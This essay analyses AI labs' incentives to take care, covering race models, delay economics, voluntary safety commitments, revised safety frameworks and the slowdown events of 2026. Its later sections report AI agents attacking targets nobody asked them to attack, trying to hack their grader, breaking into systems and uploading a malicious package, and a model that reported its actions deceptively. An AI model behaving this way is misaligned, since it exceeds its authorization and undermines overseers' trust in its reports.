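In September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called for slowing AI development. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to business, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. He also objects that Amodei wants the government to impose practices Anthropic has already adopted, so the burden would fall on others.

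Karpf's best point is that if evaluators work inside a lab but earn a fraction of what its engineers earn, many will end up applying for jobs there, and if the lab's backers pay them as well as the engineers, they aren't independent. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Amodei notes that banks accept government supervisors in their offices, but they do so only because the law requires it.

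The record on legislation is mixed for the charge of regulatory capture. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, which applied only to the largest models. They should have welcomed it if safety rules mainly protected big companies from small ones. Anthropic's cautious support fits a narrower version of the charge, in which a lab that has already paid for safety work wants equally large rivals to pay too, but it fits sincere concern just as well. A lab would be much harder to suspect of self-interest if it supported a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

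A lab's warning about AI could help its sales but hurt it politically, because the warning may convince customers and investors that the product is powerful and voters that it is dangerous.

Karpf thinks Amodei is exaggerating but still wants government enforcement, though others who share his skepticism might dismiss new safety laws as part of the sales pitch. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could already be far more aggressive.

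### Tobacco and climate

People who fear AI often compare skeptics of its dangers to those who denied the harms of smoking or global warming. In both cases, companies paid to create doubt. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traced how a few scientists with ties to industry carried the same methods from tobacco to climate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of the warming forecasts by the oil company's own scientists had been accurate, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty.

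AI companies have also spent heavily to avoid rules, but the comparison with tobacco is otherwise poor. Epidemiologists could count deaths from lung cancer, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast, and honest experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Prominent skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor ask for rules themselves, which a lab paying for skepticism would be unlikely to want. Unlike cigarette executives in the 1960s, some AI chief executives have warned that their own product might end civilization.

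A later episode from the tobacco industry is closer to the AI case. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Smaller competitors complained that the law's advertising restrictions would lock in Philip Morris's lead. The company had its own reasons for supporting the law, which still gave regulators powers that health campaigners had sought for years. Anthropic's support for safety rules could likewise be both self-interested and useful.

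The tobacco companies' largest bill came from lawsuits that state attorneys general brought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after Congress failed to pass a national settlement earlier that year. The attorneys general now suing OpenAI could also get results before Congress does, and they can point to injured people. The incidents that bear on fears about loss of control have so far been break-ins to other companies' computers, which leave a court much less harm to measure.

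## Why labs under weak pressure take less care, and when they do not

Laws, lawsuits and scandals make AI safer only if they change what labs do. The fourth premise is that competing labs take less care when carelessness has few consequences for them. Economic theory supports this under fairly common conditions, and the labs' record on safety promises mostly fits it. But labs have also taken costly precautions that no law required, and some of the people racing hardest say they are racing because AI is dangerous.

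### When a delay pays for itself

Suppose a lab has finished a model and could spend a few more months testing it. The delay would cost the lab C in lost sales. By the lab's own estimate, it would lower the chance of a disaster by D. If the disaster happened, the lab would lose L through damage to its own business and F through penalties that other people impose, such as court awards. A lab that cares only about its own money should delay if

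D × (L + F) > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay costs a lab $0.5 billion (C) and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point (D), and that the disaster would cost the lab $10 billion (L). Without a penalty, the delay saves the lab an average of $0.1 billion, which is less than it costs. The penalty for a disaster (F) would have to exceed $40 billion to change the decision. If the lab's managers think the delay lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, the penalty has to exceed $490 billion. Managers who doubt the danger therefore need the threat of a larger penalty before they will accept the delay.

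This holds for penalties a lab pays only after a disaster. A regulator could instead fine the lab for skipping the tests, whether or not anything went wrong. With a fine of P, the lab should delay if D × L + P > C.

| How far managers think the delay lowers the chance of disaster | Penalty needed if the lab pays only after a disaster | Fine needed if the lab pays for skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|
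| 1 percentage point | $40 billion | $0.40 billion |
| 0.1 points | $490 billion | $0.49 billion |
| 0.01 points | $4,990 billion | $0.499 billion |

Skeptical managers would ignore almost any threat of being sued after a catastrophe, but a fine for skipping tests influences them nearly as much as it does worried managers. The fine has to be large, and larger still if the lab might not get caught. In this example, California's $1 million maximum is about 400 times too small, while Europe's maximum, which is $300 million for a lab with $10 billion in revenue, is only a little too small.

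D can be small even if managers fear a disaster. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one lab's delay barely changes the chance of disaster. So a lab may skip the tests because it doubts the danger or because it doubts that its own caution would reduce it.

Delay may also harm a lab less than it seems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model. A single rise in a share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

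### A race in which everyone knows the danger

Competition gives labs a reason to cut corners even if none of them doubts the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
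- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If μ is large, the race depends mostly on skill. If μ is small, a team can easily get ahead by skimping on safety.

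Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier for nothing. That costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

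s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know their own capability or everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
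|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes teams less safe, because they learn when they need to take risks. A team that discovers it is weak will cut its safety, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. If all the teams are weak, one of them wins with a reckless design. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead of the runner-up by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, so with e = 1 a lead of 0.2 leaves it only 20% safe. A leader that couldn't see how close its rival was would be more careful on average. But when μ and e are both low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

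The model has no outside penalties, but it's easy to add one. Suppose that a team whose AI causes a disaster must pay f, measured in units of what success is worth. When no team knows any capability, the safety level becomes

s = (μ(1 + f)/n + f) / (e + f).

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a penalty equal to the value of success (f = 1) raises the safety level from 40% to 90%, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. Outside pressure therefore has a very large effect in this race, as the fourth premise predicts. But this assumes that someone survives to collect the penalty and that the winner can pay it.

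Unlike the teams in the model, real labs release many AI systems instead of one, so they can learn from small accidents, and second place can still be very profitable. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their designs are, and they take the risks anyway. Convincing every lab that AI is dangerous therefore might not be enough to make any of them careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a catastrophe harms all competitors alike. Competitors then race however large the catastrophe would be, although many people assume that a large enough one would deter everyone from releasing AI too early. A lab that expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the size of the loss gives it no reason to wait. A penalty that falls only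 on the lab responsible would give it a reason to wait.

### Promises that head off a law

A lab may also take care because it wants to prevent legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied this kind of self-regulation among polluting companies. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies clean up enough on their own, the public would gain too little from a law to make campaigning worthwhile.

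A stripped-down version shows where doubt comes in. Suppose that the public values a strict law at v, that campaigning for it costs K, and that companies voluntarily provide a share x of the law's benefits. The public won't campaign if v(1 − x) is no more than K, so companies can prevent a campaign by providing

x = 1 − K/v.

If people value the law at $100 million (v) and K is $40 million, both invented figures, companies have to provide 60% of what the law would. If doubt about the danger halves v to $50 million, companies only have to provide 20%. If v is $40 million or less, they don't have to provide anything. Public doubt could therefore make labs less careful even if the law stays the same.

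Research on pollution provides some evidence for this. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies released less toxic material when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. People who join such groups may also be customers and employees, so companies may have been responding to them as well as to the threat of regulation.

Companies seem able to reduce pressure for regulation by adopting voluntary programs. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, especially if every company in the industry took part. A joint pledge by AI labs might likewise reduce the pressure on them while requiring little of them. However, Americans may be harder to placate in this case, because most have little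 or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

If this theory is right, labs will promise more when a law looks more likely, and they will be quickest to drop the commitments they find most burdensome.

### Did companies keep their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the 16 companies that eventually signed had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

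Companies did best where a promise also served their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, and the average score for this was 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the scores it lists for individual companies.)

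This seems to fit the fourth premise, but Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, and a company may protect its models well without describing how. Some of the low scorers also hardly develop models of their own. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 hadn't published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

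The frameworks that do exist are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some of the gap is understandable, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But labs could have done much better by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

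The frameworks were weakest on loss of control, the harm that worried researchers fear most, with a median score of 6% for measures against it. Labs tended to describe research they planned to do rather than safeguards they would use. The low score may partly reflect the labs' honesty, since nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system.

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. No company scored above a C− for its preparations against existential risk. The institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and several panel members are well known for their concern about AI, so a more skeptical panel might have graded less harshly. The overall grades below come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

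| Lab | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Score for risk governance in its safety framework | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 12% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | Fourth place |
| xAI | Didn't sign | 16% | Fail |

These labs face the same American laws but their scores differ widely, so legal pressure can't fully explain the scores. Mistral, a French company, came last in the index even though Europe has the strictest AI law. But the index stopped collecting evidence before regulators could fine these companies under that law, so Mistral's score isn't yet a fair test of it.

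### Frameworks that changed

Some labs have loosened their frameworks since publishing them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that promise and said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into something it may do. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

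Google DeepMind's changes were mixed. It replaced the three internal councils named in its framework with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know who decides. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. But the Future of Life Institute credits it with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

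Judging a model's risk against that of rival models is reasonable in a single case, because keeping one more model off the market achieves little if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But if every lab does this, the risk can keep rising. Suppose the best available models carry a 1% risk of disaster, and each new release is allowed to be a tenth riskier than what is already on the market. After ten releases the risk can reach about 2.6%, although no single release raised it by more than a tenth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is also true, and a rule that bound all the labs would solve both problems.

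The Future of Life Institute found that five leading labs had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared a danger threshold. This is roughly what the self-regulation theory predicts. Labs wrote more where laws would soon require documents, and they retreated from their most burdensome promise, which no upcoming law required.

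### If-then commitments

Many of the safety frameworks are built on if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches an ability defined in advance. For example, a lab may promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab will add filters to block such help and guard the model more closely against theft.

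A commitment to add safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability should appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Someone who thinks the ability will never arrive can accept the commitment because they expect never to pay for the safeguards. If the safeguards would cost $1 billion and a skeptic puts the chance of needing them at 1%, the commitment costs an average of $10 million by the skeptic's own estimate. Someone who is worried gets the safeguards if the ability does appear. Neither has to persuade the other first, because a test of the model will show whether the safeguards are needed.

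This works only if the test gives a clear answer, the safeguards are possible, and the lab keeps its word once doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, has had trouble with all three.

The policy worked for a while. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons in order to comply, and activated the required safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards do exist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

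But testing was less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were too ambiguous to settle the disagreement between skeptics and people who were worried, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added the safeguards as a precaution, but says its uncertainty made it hard to convince other labs and governments to act.

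A single company may also be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

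The commitments that replaced it depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
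- All competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches them.

These are the situations in which a lab gives up least by being careful. In the race model, too, a leader with a large lead can be careful with little risk of being overtaken. The most dangerous situation is a close race against careless rivals, and in that case Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

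Anthropic argues that the old pledge could have made the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also says it could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. A modest promise that a lab will keep may well be better than an ambitious one that it will break. But a promise that the lab can rewrite when keeping it is about to become difficult does little to reassure people who doubted it from the start.

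Anthropic blamed the rewrite on an "anti-regulatory political climate", ambiguous tests, and requirements that no company could meet alone. By this account, weak outside pressure on Anthropic and its rivals helped persuade it to promise less. This isn't proof, because a company has an obvious interest in blaming politicians for its own retreat. But doubt within Anthropic about the danger of AI is very unlikely to be the explanation, since its leaders are among the most worried people in the industry.

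### Restraint that no law required

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026, although no law required it to. On a simple reading of the fourth premise, the company would have been expected to sell the model to everyone.

Several explanations fit the decision rule. A lab gives up less by withholding a model from the public than by not building it, because it can still use the model itself and offer it to selected customers. The lab may also have expected a large loss if something went wrong. A company that sells to banks and hospitals would lose business if its model helped someone break into them, and would probably face lawsuits too. Fear of such losses can make a lab careful without any new safety law, but it is still a response to outside pressure.

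Reputation probably affects some labs more than others. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A lab that recruits people by promising to be careful has more to lose from a scandal than one that doesn't. This could help explain why Anthropic and xAI score so differently under the same laws. It also means that bad ratings have the least effect on labs that don't mind being seen as careless.

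Employees who believe AI is dangerous can press their own lab to be careful. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would compel the company to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also promises to protect staff who report violations, and not to impose agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If managers ignored the policy, worried employees could complain, resign or go to the press. This pressure depends heavily on employees believing in the danger, since engineers who think it is imaginary won't resign over it. Doubt among AI researchers could therefore weaken caution more directly than doubt among voters does.

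Some managers may not want to cause a disaster, whatever it would cost the company. Their lab counts harm to other people as its own loss, so it values L at more than its accounts would show. With the earlier figures and no outside penalty, a lab that thinks the delay would lower the risk by one percentage point should delay if it values the harm at more than $50 billion. If it thinks the delay would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, that threshold rises to $500 billion, so even a conscientious lab takes less care if it doubts the danger.

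Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, and the Mythos decision is compatible with all of them. It would be more revealing if a lab kept up a precaution after it had stopped being easy, popular or useful for recruiting. The pledge to pause came close to such a precaution, but Anthropic gave it up before ever having to act on it.

### When belief in the danger speeds up the race

Some people who fear AI have also helped build it. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes being haunted by the question of whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the danger depends on how the builders behave. He argues that if many groups can build powerful AI, how they do it matters enormously.

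This reasoning can be sound. Suppose either a careless lab or a careful one is certain to build advanced AI first, and the careless lab would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the careful one a 5% chance. Someone who can replace the careless lab with the careful one should do so. But founding a new lab adds a competitor without removing the old one, and this may make all the other labs hurry.

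In the race model with μ = 2, e = 1 and no information about capability, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. The new team can't offset this just by being careful, because if it chose full safety while the other four stayed at a safety level of 40%, it would win only about 3% of the time. To offset the added risk, a careful newcomer has to be considerably more capable than its rivals or change how they behave.

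Anthropic hoped to do the latter through what it calls a "race to the top", in which labs copy each other's safeguards. In the model, a newcomer that lowered enmity among all five teams from 1 to 0.8 would exactly cancel the harm it did by joining the race. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence that labs did copy each other, as is lawmakers' later decision to require labs to publish them. But the retreat from pledges to pause suggests that labs can also copy each other's excuses for taking less care.

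Fear of AI can lead a lab to slow down if it thinks its own model might be dangerous, or to try to finish first if it thinks a rival's model would be a disaster. In the race model, fear of a rival works like enmity (e), because it lowers the value a lab places on a world in which the rival wins. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. Telling each lab that the others are reckless could therefore do more harm than telling all of them that AI is safe.

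The objection doesn't show that public doubt would make the labs more careful. A lab that races because it fears its rivals would still fear them if voters lost interest, and it would have less reason to expect a law that slowed everyone down. Doubt inside the labs wouldn't end the race either, because powerful AI is worth a great deal of money even to people who think it is safe. A frightened lab might find it easier to slow down if it were confident that its rivals had to slow down too. According to Anthropic's current policy, the best way to achieve its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety case of every relevant frontier developer.

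## What labs did as public alarm rose and fell from 2023 to 2026

If doubt about AI danger weakens the pressure on labs, labs should take more care when alarm rises and less when it fades. Attention to catastrophic risk rose sharply in 2023, governments lost interest in 2024 and 2025, and alarm reached a new peak in the second half of 2026. These three periods allow only a rough test, because even if labs' caution rose or fell at random, it would have a one in eight chance of matching the direction of attention every time. The timing of particular decisions and the differences between labs are better evidence than the overall pattern.

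### 2023: promises but no pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the labs to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would check, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

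In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence statement about extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, so some of the alarm came from the people it might have pressured.

No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the March letter and announced a new lab, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He didn't present that schedule as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance.

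In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first voluntary safety commitments to the White House. OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where governments including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. Leading labs agreed to let governments test new models. Several had published their safety policies in the days before the summit at the British government's request.

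Those policies are the clearest sign from 2023 that attention changed what labs did. They also required little sacrifice. OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-4 Turbo, four days after the summit ended. Its promise on superintelligence research would have required much more, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after ten months. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

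The labs may have had a good reason not to pause in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause then made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a pause was the wrong thing to demand, however strong the pressure for it. But he gave this explanation three years later, and it addresses only part of what the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted. They also called for shared safety rules and outside checks, which the labs could have agreed on without having more capable models to study.

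### 2024 and 2025: governments change the subject

In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI barely changed from 2023 to 2026. Over the same period, governments went from treating AI mainly as a danger to treating it mainly as an opportunity.

The change was obvious at the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French hosts called an "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight in January (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Six months later he published a plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

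The main reason may have been worry about China rather than doubt about the danger. Three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, which gave officials who were worried about AI a reason to worry about China as well.

Some kinds of caution weakened. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of its newer models only days; OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

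But other kinds of caution grew stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched on new safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, while federal officials were asking for less caution. Meta and several other companies published their first safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul the previous May. They did so even though the governments that had obtained the commitment had turned to other priorities.

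Labs seem to have cut back on practices that took time or disclosed information, while keeping or adding safeguards when their own tests indicated a need. Weaker government pressure could explain the cuts, but so could competition, since labs were releasing models more often and would have had less time to test each one. Neither explains the new biological safeguards. Weaker government pressure may also have had a delayed effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a year after the Paris summit, and partly blamed the political climate.

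### 2026: break-ins, warnings and a shelved model

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. The most alarming case was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. By Amodei's account, a swarm of these agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

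Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by the company's own models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

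On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

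Some signatories went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that labs must coordinate to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the same article, there is also pressure against a slowdown because about 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI.

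The public took notice on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on AI, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate under the pressure they faced, but not fake. Coxon said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed the next day, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

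Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on labs to slow down, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and Altman's promise that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators work inside the company. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were also supportive.

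President Trump wasn't. Garekar reports that he called the labs' concerns "a hoax" and said that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. (Philip Morris supported tobacco regulation in 2009, though it didn't expect to go bankrupt.)

On September 16 an opinion piece in TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, complained that no lab had named a model it would delay over safety concerns. Twelve days later, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product the following month. OpenAI's head of safety,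 Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within authorized limits and how it reported what it had done during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The next day, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed and said it was only a start.

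Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

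The same day, OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on these limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. No other lab has to agree to the limits, and OpenAI hasn't yet held back a model because of them.

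### How much the delays slowed AI down

OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 in October, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a better model. This still cost OpenAI money, because it had already paid to train a model it couldn't sell.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead. But Anthropic stopped only pretraining, and its researchers kept working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

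He expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic maintains it while AI development accelerates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also examines waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
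| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new model. The delays don't add up in full, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the apparent consistency between the two sets of estimates isn't independent confirmation. That forecasting model also assumes that AI can dramatically speed up its own development.

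Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide nearly that much time. Even if Anthropic did no research during six 14-day waits, it would lose only 84 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

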